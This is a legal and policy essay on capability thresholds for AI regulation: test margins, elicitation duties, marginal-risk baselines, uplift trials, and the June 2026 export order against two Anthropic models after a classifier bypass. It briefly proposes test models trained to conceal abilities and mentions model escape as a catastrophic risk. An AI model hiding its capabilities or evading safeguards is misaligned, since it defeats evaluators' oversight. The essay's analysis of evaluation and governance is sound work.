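where *θ* is the model's ability and *b* is the question's difficulty. When the two are equal the chance is 50%, and when ability is two units higher it is about 88%. Testers can therefore compare models that answered different sets of questions, because the scale allows for how hard each set was. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) applied such a scale to science, mathematics, coding and cyber questions and found that estimated ability rose with models' release dates in all four fields. But such scales can be imprecise too. Anthropic's combined index puts Mythos 5.1 at 162, with a 95% range from 158 to 169, and Opus 5 at 161, with a range from 157 to 167. No official could fit a legal line between them.

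A law can allow for sampling error by setting its threshold a margin below the dangerous level. If the dangerous level is 50% and the test has 100 tasks, the law could apply from a score of 40%, since a model that truly succeeds half the time would score that low only about 3% of the time. With 1,000 tasks, it could apply from 47%. Developers of harmless models would then have a reason to pay for larger tests, because a larger test needs a smaller margin. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* recommends margins for another reason, that dangerous abilities may appear unexpectedly. The margin needed to allow for that, or for poor elicitation, is much harder to determine.

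The law should address poor elicitation by imposing a duty on developers rather than prescribing a formula. A statute could require the developer to test a version of the model that does not refuse requests, to supply the tools and budget that a serious attacker would have, and to keep full records of the attempts. Courts know how to judge good faith from such records. An engineer's message suggesting a smaller budget because the last score was too high would be damaging evidence, comparable to what was found in Volkswagen's files. Gupta and Reddie argue that benchmarks used to guide policy should be treated as claims about measurement. On that view, the developer, or whoever runs the test, should also have to show that a high score corresponds to a real ability to do harm.

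Lawmakers could instead presume that a very capable model has a dangerous capability unless its developer shows otherwise. OpenAI did something like this in August 2026, when it strengthened safeguards because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's Critical level. It is hard to prove that a model lacks a capability. If a model fails a task 100 times out of 100, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. An attacker who made 50 independent attempts at that rate would have a 78% chance of at least one success. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts without a success. Lawmakers would have to specify how much doubt is acceptable, or developers could never rebut the presumption.

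With these repairs, hacking tests are probably good enough to trigger safeguards, because an exploit either works or it doesn't and testers can keep finding new targets. Biology tests can justify precautions, but they measure knowledge much better than the ability to make a weapon. Comparing people with and without a model's help also raises problems. Neither kind of test seems reliable enough for a single score to justify a criminal conviction.

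### What would settle the question

Analytical chemists routinely send identical samples to many laboratories and compare the results. A similar experiment with AI models would be useful to both supporters and sceptics of capability tests. An organiser would give five or more independent laboratories the same frozen versions of several models, along with a legal definition and a budget, and each laboratory would decide which models met the definition. If they nearly always agreed, including on borderline models, courts could have some confidence in a single laboratory's finding. If their scores differed by 15 points, allowing a margin of a few points would not make the definition workable.

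Companies' existing test results are hard to compare and to check independently. OpenAI and Anthropic both use tests of the same name from Dyno Therapeutics, in which a model predicts whether altered virus shells will assemble properly. OpenAI gives the model 5,000 examples with known results and access to the web, while the version Anthropic uses as its benchmark provides neither. The two companies also score the answers differently. Even on the virology test they share, OpenAI's indicative threshold is 31% and Anthropic's is 22%. Anterola and colleagues want companies to adopt a shared measurement procedure because of such differences. METR's review of Mythos 5.1 agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about AI research, but it relied mainly on scores, answers and an interview that Anthropic supplied.

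Agreement between laboratories would not be enough to show that a test is accurate, since five laboratories using SWE-bench Verified would all have reported the same misleading score. The organiser should therefore include some models whose makers had trained them to conceal a known ability, without telling the laboratories which ones. It should also check whether the scores predicted how the models did on tasks that nobody had seen when the laboratories reported. For hacking, software makers disclose enough new flaws each month to supply those tasks. For biology, the check would have to use harmless organisms, and experts would still disagree about how much success with those reveals about a model's ability to help make a weapon.

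## What the model's help is compared with

Almost every definition of misuse danger compares what people can do with the model and what they could do otherwise. Textbooks, search engines and older models also help people do dangerous things, so a definition without this comparison would cover a good chemistry library. Even if five laboratories agreed that 30% of novices using a new model could complete a dangerous task, they wouldn't know how much the model had helped, because some of those novices would have succeeded without it.

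The comparison matters less when a model acts alone. Anterola and colleagues note that OpenAI's cyber thresholds don't specify an alternative to compare the model with. The thresholds describe attacks that the model carries out itself, so testers don't have to subtract what a novice could do without it.

### One result, several answers

Drafters can choose from at least five baselines:

- no tools at all;
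- the internet without AI;
- the AI models that companies have already released;
- only those models that anyone can download, which nobody can withdraw;
- the world as it stood on a fixed date, with whatever tools people had then.

In a hypothetical trial, novices succeed 5% of the time with no tools, 15% with web search, 20% with last year's models and 30% with the new model. The success rate with the new model is six times the rate with no tools, twice the rate with web search and one and a half times the rate with last year's models. A law covering any model that at least doubles a novice's chances would therefore cover the new model if the baseline were no tools or web search, but not if it were last year's models.

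The baseline still matters if drafters count percentage points instead of ratios, since the new model adds 25, 15 or 10 points depending on which baseline they choose. Koessler and colleagues point out that if the baseline includes existing AI, drafters must also decide whether a company's own earlier models count or only its competitors'.

### Public information in California and in Congress

California's SB 53 compares a model's help with other sources only through its exclusion for public information (reproduced by the law firm Mayer Brown, 2025). The exclusion covers information that people can already get in a substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore rely on a textbook to claim the exclusion, but not on a rival's chatbot, even one that is equally helpful and came out a month earlier.

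The FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, replaces "expert-level assistance" with "assistance that is not publicly available". Suppose model A, released to the public in January, is the first to offer some kind of help with a pathogen, and model B offers the same help in June. B's developer can argue that the assistance was already publicly available from A. On the most literal reading, A's own help became publicly available when A came out, so the phrase would exempt A too. A court would surely reject that result, but it would still have to decide whether A counts as a public source when it considers B.

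The bill also contains California's exclusion, including the words about foundation models, but this may not solve the problem, because an exclusion only removes things from a definition and this definition may never have covered B's help. The government could argue that Congress would have had little reason to rule out foundation models as a source in one clause if they counted as a source in another. B's developer would answer that Congress left those words out of the weapons clause, and that the exclusion concerns "information" while the weapons clause concerns "assistance". Both arguments are reasonable, and Congress could avoid the dispute by repeating the words "from a source other than a foundation model" in the weapons clause.

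The change of wording also affects which kinds of help count. Expert tutoring based entirely on public textbooks is expert-level assistance, but it might not meet the federal wording, which requires assistance that is unavailable to the public. A small unpublished trick could meet that wording without being expert-level, although it would still have to contribute materially to a catastrophe.

California's exclusion also has gaps. If someone posts a model's answer on a website, the website is arguably a source other than a foundation model, so a developer could use the exclusion when a competitor's model output has leaked online. Counting only information published before a stated date would close this gap. The phrase "substantially similar form" is also open to dispute when a model assembles facts from fifty papers into one clear procedure. The exclusion would be harder to apply to troubleshooting,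 since no published source answers a novice's question about a photograph of a failed experiment.

### What companies compare their models with

Companies disagree about the baseline even more than legislators do. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to competitors' models. The table's quotations for Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon come from that paper and are current as of October 2025. Anthropic's entry is based on its July 2026 policy, and OpenAI's is based on its 2025 framework, which OpenAI has since said it is rewriting.

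| Company | What it compares the model's help with | Effect of a rival's similar model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | For novel biological and chemical weapons, a world with only the best AI models of 2023, given as an example | It keeps its own minimum protections, but its stricter recommendations depend on other developers |
| OpenAI | For biological and chemical weapons, the tools available in 2021; no baseline for cyberattacks | It may reduce safeguards, under conditions |
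| Google DeepMind | For cyberattacks, a world without generative AI | It may lower its security if public models with similar abilities have weaker security |
| Meta | Whether the threat could happen without this particular model | A rival's model can keep Meta's below the critical threshold |
| Microsoft | Currently available tools, including downloadable models | The baseline rises |
| Amazon | Public research and existing tools, "such as internet search" | Unclear, because "existing tools" might include models |

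OpenAI's clause has the most detailed conditions. The company must rigorously confirm that a rival has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards, and must judge that relaxing its own safeguards "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. A rival's safeguards are difficult to check because companies keep many of them confidential and some cannot be detected from a model's answers.

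Anthropic used to have a similar clause, which let it lower its required safeguards if another developer crossed a threshold without equivalent measures. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) instead separates what the company plans to do regardless of other developers from what it thinks the whole industry should do. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company will keep at least its existing filters, access controls and security measures for chemical and biological weapons whatever its competitors do. It won't promise to meet the stricter recommendations alone, because it fears the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace of AI development.

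Meta's test has a logical problem because its critical threshold applies only if the threat scenario would not occur without "this particular model". If two companies release models that can each guide a novice through an attack, the attack could still happen if either model were missing, so neither is critical. Williams and colleagues compare this with a worker who develops cancer after exposure at five asbestos mines, where any two would have been enough to cause it. Each mine's operator could argue that the worker would have become ill anyway, but some courts would still hold all five liable.

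*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticises Microsoft's approach for a related reason: the company's judgment of risk depends on how much risk other companies tolerate. The EU's Code of Practice allows some comparison of this kind. Williams and colleagues read it as allowing developers to compare their security with that of openly available models, but find it less clear whether developers can do the same for their other safeguards.

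### What the trials found

Controlled trials could in principle replace these assumptions with measurements. The largest recent trial is by Gupta and colleagues at Amazon, whose results on written attack plans were discussed earlier. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had novices work in a real laboratory on tasks that model producing a virus from its genetic sequence. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest.

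| Trial | Novices | Comparison group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues, July 2026 | 527 | A search engine | Material uplift for radiological weapons only |
| Hong and colleagues, February 2026 | 153 | The internet, with AI tools blocked | 5.2% completed the core laboratory work with AI and 6.6% without; across all tasks, an estimated 1.4-fold uplift (95% range 0.74 to 2.62) |
| Zhang and colleagues, February 2026 | 57 | The internet without AI | 4.16 times as accurate with AI (95% range 2.63 to 6.87) |

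The second and third trials used many of the same models from mid-2025 and nearly the same baseline, but one found a fourfold improvement and the other, a laboratory trial, could not confirm any. The main difference was the task. Laboratory participants had to handle living cells and choose the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They worked for eight weeks without human guidance, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. The AI group still got further through most of the intermediate steps.

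The laboratory result doesn't show that the models were harmless. Only four people in the AI group and five in the other completed the core work, far fewer than the researchers expected when they planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The range for the pooled estimate includes both no help and more than a doubling, so these results could not have shown whether the models met a legal threshold of twofold uplift.

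In Zhang and colleagues' trial, novices with AI outscored experts who had only the internet on three of the four problem sets that allowed the comparison. The models often scored even higher alone, which suggests the novices weren't using them well. Uplift therefore depends on the user's skill with AI as well as on the model, and it could rise without a new model as people get more practice.

Gupta and colleagues' rule for "material" uplift would fit badly with a statute that referred to doubling. They required a gain of at least 10% of the scale for both new and revised plans, which is ten percentage points on a scale from 0 to 100%. The experts' lowest average estimate of the chance that an AI-assisted biological plan would deliver a weapon was 7%. Even if the model had doubled that chance from 3.5%, the gain would have been too small to count as material. After the trial, Amazon retrained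 the model and strengthened its filters, and the revised version no longer exceeded the study's thresholds for radiological weapons.

The older RAND trial also gave its comparison group only the internet, so none of these four trials measured how much more a new model helps than last year's models, the comparison some company frameworks use. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools with firewalls, but four of the 76 people in their internet group still reported occasionally using AI to study.

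Comparing a new model with a recent one also takes a much larger trial. At the usual statistical standards (5% significance and 80% power), distinguishing a 30% success rate from the 15% that novices achieve with web search takes about 120 people per group. Distinguishing it from the 20% they achieve with last year's models takes about 290. If a release raised success only from 20% to 24%, detecting the change would take about 1,700 people per group, so a company running smaller trials could honestly report no measurable uplift after every such release.

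The prominent cyberattack results described earlier come from AI models working alone. Researchers who want to estimate how much AI helps human attackers can do so by modeling the risk. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) starts with a world in which attackers gain nothing significant from AI, then estimates how much risk rises once all the attackers in a scenario use it fully. The result depends on the estimates at each step, but the paper states its baseline.

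### Whether to excuse a model that adds little

Comparing a model with what is already available is known as the marginal risk approach. The argument for it is that a law should not punish a developer for a model that adds no risk. Suppose an equally capable model is free to download, and a regulator makes the developer of a new one block most questions about viruses. A would-be attacker uses the download instead, while biologists lose a useful tool. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) makes this argument for downloadable models and considers their added risk minimal if they only replicate abilities that are already cheap and easy to get.

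Williams and colleagues accept marginal risk as generally sensible but doubt that it justifies matching a competitor's weaker safeguards. The argument depends on attackers knowing about the other model and being able to switch to it easily. Some may know only the famous models, or lack the hardware to run a downloaded one. It also depends on a second unprotected model adding nothing to the first, but an attacker might use one for planning and the other for writing code. Harm from accidents, such as bad medical advice, is likely to grow with the number of people using unsafe models, so a competitor's failings do not justify weaker safeguards against them.

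Even if every comparison is accurate, small increases accumulate. Suppose that novices succeed 15% of the time with web search and that each new model raises the success rate by a fifth. No single release comes close to doubling the rate, but after four releases it is 31%, more than double the original. A single company could do this by releasing its improvements in small steps, if its own earlier models counted as part of the baseline. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls this accumulation "risk creep" in *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*.

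Koessler and colleagues identify a worse version, in which each company is reckless partly because it expects its competitors to be. This is a good reason for a law to treat marginal risk differently than a company does. A company can't control its competitors, so it has some reason to take their models as given, but a legislature can regulate all the companies in its jurisdiction at once. If models A and B are equally dangerous and both run as online services, the law can require safeguards on both, and neither developer should be able to use the other's model as an excuse for not having them.

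The marginal argument is much stronger when the other model is already on thousands of private computers, or when its developer is in a country that won't cooperate. Restricting a new model may then achieve little, at least against attackers who can run the other one. This is a reason to reconsider which safeguards are worth the burden they impose, but it doesn't make the ability less dangerous.

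### A baseline with a date

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers at least state whether their baseline includes modern AI. A statute could go further and freeze the baseline, for example by comparing every model with the tools available at the end of 2023. In the example of four small releases, the fourth model's assessment would then count the whole increase over what novices could do in 2023. Two equally capable models would also get the same result regardless of which came out first.

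The Frontier Model Forum objects that a fixed standard could handicap a careful developer whose competitors ignore it, and that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI. A law that applied the same baseline to everyone would largely answer the first objection, at least within its territory. The second is harder to answer, because if laboratory kits become much simpler, a novice with 2023 software might succeed more often in 2030 than in 2023. Testers could give both groups the same modern equipment and freeze only the information and the AI, to measure the contribution of AI alone.

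To compare a model's help with the tools of 2023, somebody would have to preserve working copies of that year's best models and an archive of the web from the same time, because companies retire models and websites change. Even then, the comparison would become less natural, since by 2030 many participants will have grown up with AI and may be unusually bad at working without it.

A baseline frozen at 2023 would also eventually stop distinguishing between models, because nearly all of them would be far better than anything from that year. That would be correct if they were all dangerous, but legislators might decide that society had adapted and choose a later date. They should first have to publish how much the risk had grown since the old date. Otherwise, the new date would hide that increase, just as a shifting baseline does.

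Cumulative accounting would keep that record. Once a year, a regulator could estimate how often novices succeed with the best tools then available and compare this with the frozen baseline. The legislature could set a ceiling on the total increase. Once that ceiling was reached, every model with the ability would need stronger safeguards, whichever company had released the latest one. For cybercrime, the regulator could also check its estimates against recorded harm. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) gives the example of a forecast that damage will rise tenfold. If recorded yearly harm does not increase, the forecasters should review their model. Biological attacks are too rare for such a check.

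Marginal risk could still matter when the regulator chooses safeguards. A developer might ask for a lighter requirement if it could show that an equally capable model was free to download and that attackers were using it. OpenAI's conditions would be a reasonable starting point for such an exception, but the regulator rather than the developer would decide whether the evidence was good enough.

The most useful missing evidence is how readily attackers switch to another model. When a company bans users for seeking help with weapons, it could tell the regulator and other developers, who could check whether the same people appeared on other services. If most moved to another service within days, safeguards on one model would achieve little, and regulators would have to act on all the services together. If most gave up, each company's safeguards would be worth having even while a competitor had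 none. People who moved to a downloaded model would be much harder to trace, and the marginal argument depends mainly on them.

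## Who decides whether a model has crossed the line

Even with an agreed test and baseline, a government and a developer can disagree about a particular model, and someone has to settle the dispute. The United States had its first big dispute of this kind in June 2026, when the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an order that took two models off the market for everyone. It did so without a hearing, a published capability threshold or a written account of the danger.

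### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defending computer systems.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department on June 12. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the department ordered it to cut off access for every foreign national, in or outside the United States, including its own employees, and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could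 not reliably check its users' nationality at such short notice, so it shut down both models for all customers.

The department had used an "is informed" letter, which it sends to notify a single company privately that a particular export now needs a licence. It has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented. The department cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and a regulation on exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries.

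Neither fits very well. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the regulation is tied to specific countries, such as China and Russia, while the order covered foreigners from all countries. It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department said that remote use of software is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if they already applied.

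The department's best answer is probably that a foreign laboratory could ask Fable 5 enough questions to train a copy, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because the export rules don't treat giving a foreigner compiled software as a release of its source code, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, however, Rozenshtein (2026) thinks the legal framework is plausible on its face, since a model's answers might themselves count as controlled technology if they contain what someone needs for a cyberattack.

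One of Anthropic's customers, a company with employees in Canada, sued on June 23. Congress has exempted export control decisions from most ordinary judicial review, so a plaintiff has to argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Arguing that the department was wrong about the model is not enough.

Yet the two sides mainly disagreed about the facts. Rozenshtein summarises the government's version, as given by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. According to Sacks, a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated a bypass that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, that Anthropic refused, and that the letter was a last resort.

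Anthropic said that the bypass was essentially asking the model to read some software and fix its flaws, and that the flaws the model found were minor and already known. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that, in later tests, several weaker models could find the same flaws, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one flaw, and according to the report, every other model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

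On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, in a letter that Fortune (2026) quotes. Anthropic's foreign employees also regained access to it. The model with fewer safeguards therefore came back first, which makes sense if the worry was about who was using it. For Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless coding requests. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that the department cited a new evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models. Anthropic had also agreed to look for security risks proactively, according to DW.

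### What each side got right

The government had a better case than Anthropic's first statement suggests. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws more effectively than any other model, and Fable 5 is the same model behind a filter. When officials hear that someone has got through the filter, they can't immediately know how much else will get through. Anthropic said within hours that the bypass was harmless, but officials had no particular reason to take the company's word for it, and the government's order did produce a fix.

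Anthropic's complaint about procedure is also strong. The company says it had received only verbal evidence when it shut the models down. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that no other departments had reviewed the decision. He said the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and that CAISI, the department's testing body, is responsible for assessing models. According to Anthropic, CAISI has tested both the old and the new safeguards and agrees that they are extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to see what finding the department relied on, although such safeguards could still be too weak for a sufficiently dangerous model.

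The order also named two models instead of describing a capability. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber capabilities. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year, and the defence secretary publicly celebrated the new order. Without a published threshold, the department could not show that it would have treated a competitor the same way, though none of this proves that the order was retaliation.

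A threshold would have helped only if it specified whether to assess a model with or without its safeguards. On June 12 the agencies had not yet defined "covered frontier models" under the executive order that President Trump had signed ten days earlier. If they had defined the term by what a model can do with its safeguards removed, Fable 5 would have exceeded any sensible cyber threshold on the day of its release, and nobody would have needed a bypass to prove it. If the definition had instead covered the model as customers receive it, the case would have depended on how much the bypass added to what people could already do. Anthropic argued that weaker models could do the same things, which is a good defence if the comparison is with the previous month's models but a poor one if it is with the tools of 2023.

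Anthropic is now drafting a scale for the severity of such bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how far a bypass takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attack still takes, and how easily others could learn the technique. Officials could cite such a scale, but the proposal counts weaker AI models among the existing tools, so the same bypass would score lower every year. Mayer Brown suggests the department could itself publish technical parameters in a temporary category of its export control list, which would at least apply to every developer.

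### The European procedure

The EU's AI Act puts the burden on the provider to show that a model above the compute threshold of 10^25 operations poses no systemic risk. Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. In the notification, it can argue that the model's specific characteristics make it an exception. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, it rejects them and the model stays in the regulated class.

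For a model below the threshold, the Commission has to justify the designation using the Annex XIII criteria described earlier. After six months, a provider can ask the Commission to reconsider, but only with new, detailed and objective reasons. If the Commission refuses, the provider has to wait another six months before asking again. The provider can also challenge the designation in the EU's General Court, but the designation stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it.

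Making the provider prove its case is reasonable here, because a model in the regulated class can stay on the market, though its provider has to test it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The timing is less reasonable, because a provider that can predict how much compute a model will use may have to argue that the model is harmless before it exists.

The AI Office's formal requests for information in August help it find out what a model is, but they don't classify the model. Designation would be of little use in an emergency like the one in June, because the Commission would need its separate power to have a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

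### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act sets out a two-stage emergency procedure, according to the summary from Rep. Trahan's office. The Secretary of Commerce could issue a provisional order on a "preliminary determination" that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too imminent to wait. The provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and expire after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it with a new finding.

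Every order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. The developer could demand a fast administrative hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. After that, the developer could go to the federal district court in Washington, DC, and then to the appeals court above it. Disobeying an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime.

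Under the bill, the Secretary could still have acted on that Friday evening in June, but he would have had to give reasons and say what Anthropic needed to fix. He would also have had to conclude, at least provisionally, that Fable 5 might contribute to a disaster large enough to meet the bill's definition of catastrophic risk. Anthropic would have answered that help from Kimi K2.7 is "publicly available", which would have raised the problem with the bill's baseline described in the previous section. The real order lasted only 18 days, and a provisional order of that length would have ended before the Secretary had to make any written finding. The quality of the first, hurried statement of reasons therefore matters a great deal.

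The bill makes this procedure the only way for a federal official to restrict a model "on imminent-catastrophic-risk grounds". But in June the department relied on different grounds, the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, so a Secretary who found the new procedure inconvenient could try sending another export control letter. Congress would have to state whether the new procedure replaces that power too.

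### Anthropic's two proposals

Anthropic has long said that governments should be able to block dangerous models. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), published in the same month as the order, offers several ways to do this, which policymakers could combine. An agency could act if a developer had not published the required assessments, if its outside evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access, or if an assessment found that the model, as deployed with its safeguards, posed a significant risk of catastrophe. The remedies would range from fines to restrictions on models already in use.

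One of the optional limits would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk. Under that limit, the government could have done little in June until someone other than Amazon confirmed the problem. The framework requires evaluators to have no financial interest in the developer, and Amazon has a very large one, so its report would not have qualified as independent. The limit would make a political vendetta harder, but it would also stop an agency from using its own intelligence about, for example, a foreign group that had already learned the bypass.

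In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It was narrower than the framework. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that a model could be blocked only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent, involved more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, and came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, DC, and no other federal agency could suspend a model, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

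Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the outside evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft contained no instruction to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The bill would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending models because of catastrophic risk.

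Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the design in a reply that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse, but agreed that the standard must not be too high to meet when the power is needed. He promised to revise the wording on state laws and said that the bill would not replace export controls or other national security powers. If he is right, the government could still repeat what it did in June under Anthropic's own bill. But it might not be able to if the bar on other agencies means what TechSpot reports, so Anthropic should want to clarify that provision.

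Mowshowitz instead wants the government to take the model down first and the parties to argue about it afterwards. Cimino had compared the draft with emergency powers over workplace safety, but Mowshowitz replied that those powers let a judge issue a temporary order before hearing the employer. Such an order lasts at most five days. A court can therefore act quickly if the statute lets it, so lawmakers have less need to choose between involving a court and acting fast than the argument over the draft suggested.

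The same disagreement has reportedly held up a bill in the Senate. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that Senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune might introduce a safety bill within days, and that people following it thought no other bill could pass before 2027. The text was not public. The senators later came close to an agreement, but disputes with Anthropic put it on hold, according to a Punchbowl report relayed by Newsquawk. Anthropic reportedly objected to giving the Commerce Department ongoing power to block models.

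| Procedure | Who decides | What they have to show | How fast | When the developer can object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter of June 2026 | Commerce Department | A risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence; no published threshold | At once | Afterwards, in a narrow court challenge |
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | European Commission | Nothing above 10^25 operations, where the provider must prove an exception; otherwise, that the Annex XIII criteria justify designation | Notification within two weeks | With the notification; later by asking for reassessment or going to court |
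| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | An imminent catastrophic risk, first provisionally and then in a written finding | At once if necessary | Beforehand if time allows, then at a hearing and in court |
| Anthropic's June framework | An agency, or a court at its request | One of the listed failings, under the strictest option | Provisional measures possible in an emergency | In a fast court review |
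| Anthropic's October draft | A federal judge | A foreseeable and imminent risk above the casualty or damage figure | After a petition to the court | In court |

### How sure the decision-maker should be

These proposals differ partly because their supporters disagree about which mistake is worse. Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous, *H* the harm that an order would prevent if it is, and *C* the cost of the order if it isn't. Stopping the model does more good than harm on average when

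*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or *p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *H*)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that stopping a harmless model costs $1 billion and leaving a dangerous one available does $19 billion of harm. The government should act if it thinks there is more than a 5% chance that the model is dangerous. The usual standard in civil cases, more likely than not, makes sense only if stopping a harmless model is as bad as leaving a dangerous one available, and requiring 75% certainty makes sense only if it is three times as bad.

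This formula illustrates Calvin's objection to the draft bill. A judge who counts *C* and leaves out *H* would need to be 100% sure. No judge would take the instruction that literally, since the case would be about a catastrophic risk, but it would still push judges to require more certainty.

People who want a high standard can reply that *C* is much larger than the lost sales. In June, the organisations using Mythos 5 to defend their systems lost it along with everyone else. Critics quoted in the R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation* expect companies to delay new models if they can't predict the next order. Mowshowitz, who wants the government to be able to act first, thinks the June order permanently damaged allies' confidence in the reliability of American technology. The threat of an order also does harm. When a congressman asked how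 the government could make the next company cooperate with a voluntary scheme, Kessler cited the "tools at our disposal".

A 5% standard also means that if officials act when the chance of danger is just above 5%, about 19 out of 20 such orders will turn out to be mistakes. Each might have been justified when the Secretary signed it, but it would be very hard to tell that record from one of harassment.

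The FRONTIER Act's two stages make sense because evidence improves with time. Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and then get full access to it. Their tests would detect a real danger nine times out of ten and never raise a false alarm. If the tests find nothing, the probability of danger falls to about 1%, well below the 5% at which an order was worthwhile. The initial suspicion was enough to justify 45 days of caution, but extending that by 90 days isn't justified if nobody has been able to confirm the danger.

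The developer, however, has most of the evidence. If the government has to prove its case, the developer gains by delaying the handover of test results. A statute could let the decision-maker assume the worst about anything the developer withholds. Giving evaluators better access would also help. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in November that evaluators work inside AI companies with access like an employee's.

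### Evidence the developer can't see

Some of the evidence against a model will be secret, such as intelligence about who is using it or a bypass that others could copy. Courts have already dealt with secret evidence in national security cases. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a company with Chinese owners, to give up its wind farm projects near a US Navy site in Oregon. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, held that the company should have had a chance to see and answer the unclassified evidence before the order, but had no right to see the classified evidence. The same court would hear appeals under the FRONTIER Act.

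EU judges are somewhat stricter. In *Commission v Kadi* (2013), a Saudi businessman challenged an order that froze his assets over alleged links to terrorism. The Court of Justice held that authorities may, for good reasons, keep sensitive evidence from the person concerned, but must let judges examine it. If the authorities refuse, the judges have to decide without it.

Most of the dispute in June did not depend on intelligence sources. Anthropic could have answered the department's case properly if it had received a written description of the technique, the flaws found with it, and the reason for thinking the technique could find worse ones. Telling a developer how someone bypassed its safeguards is hardly a security risk, since the developer is the one who has to fix them.

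### A judge or a panel of experts

Judges are independent of both the department and the developer, which is valuable when one suspects the other of ill will. But few judges could tell a routine exploit from an alarming one at short notice. If they are not allowed to defer to anyone, they have to choose between each side's experts.

An expert panel could test the model itself, but the EU's scientific panel can only alert the Commission. Giving a panel the final decision would be hard to justify, because the experts would be deciding how much risk the public should accept, and many of them would have worked for the developer or its competitors.

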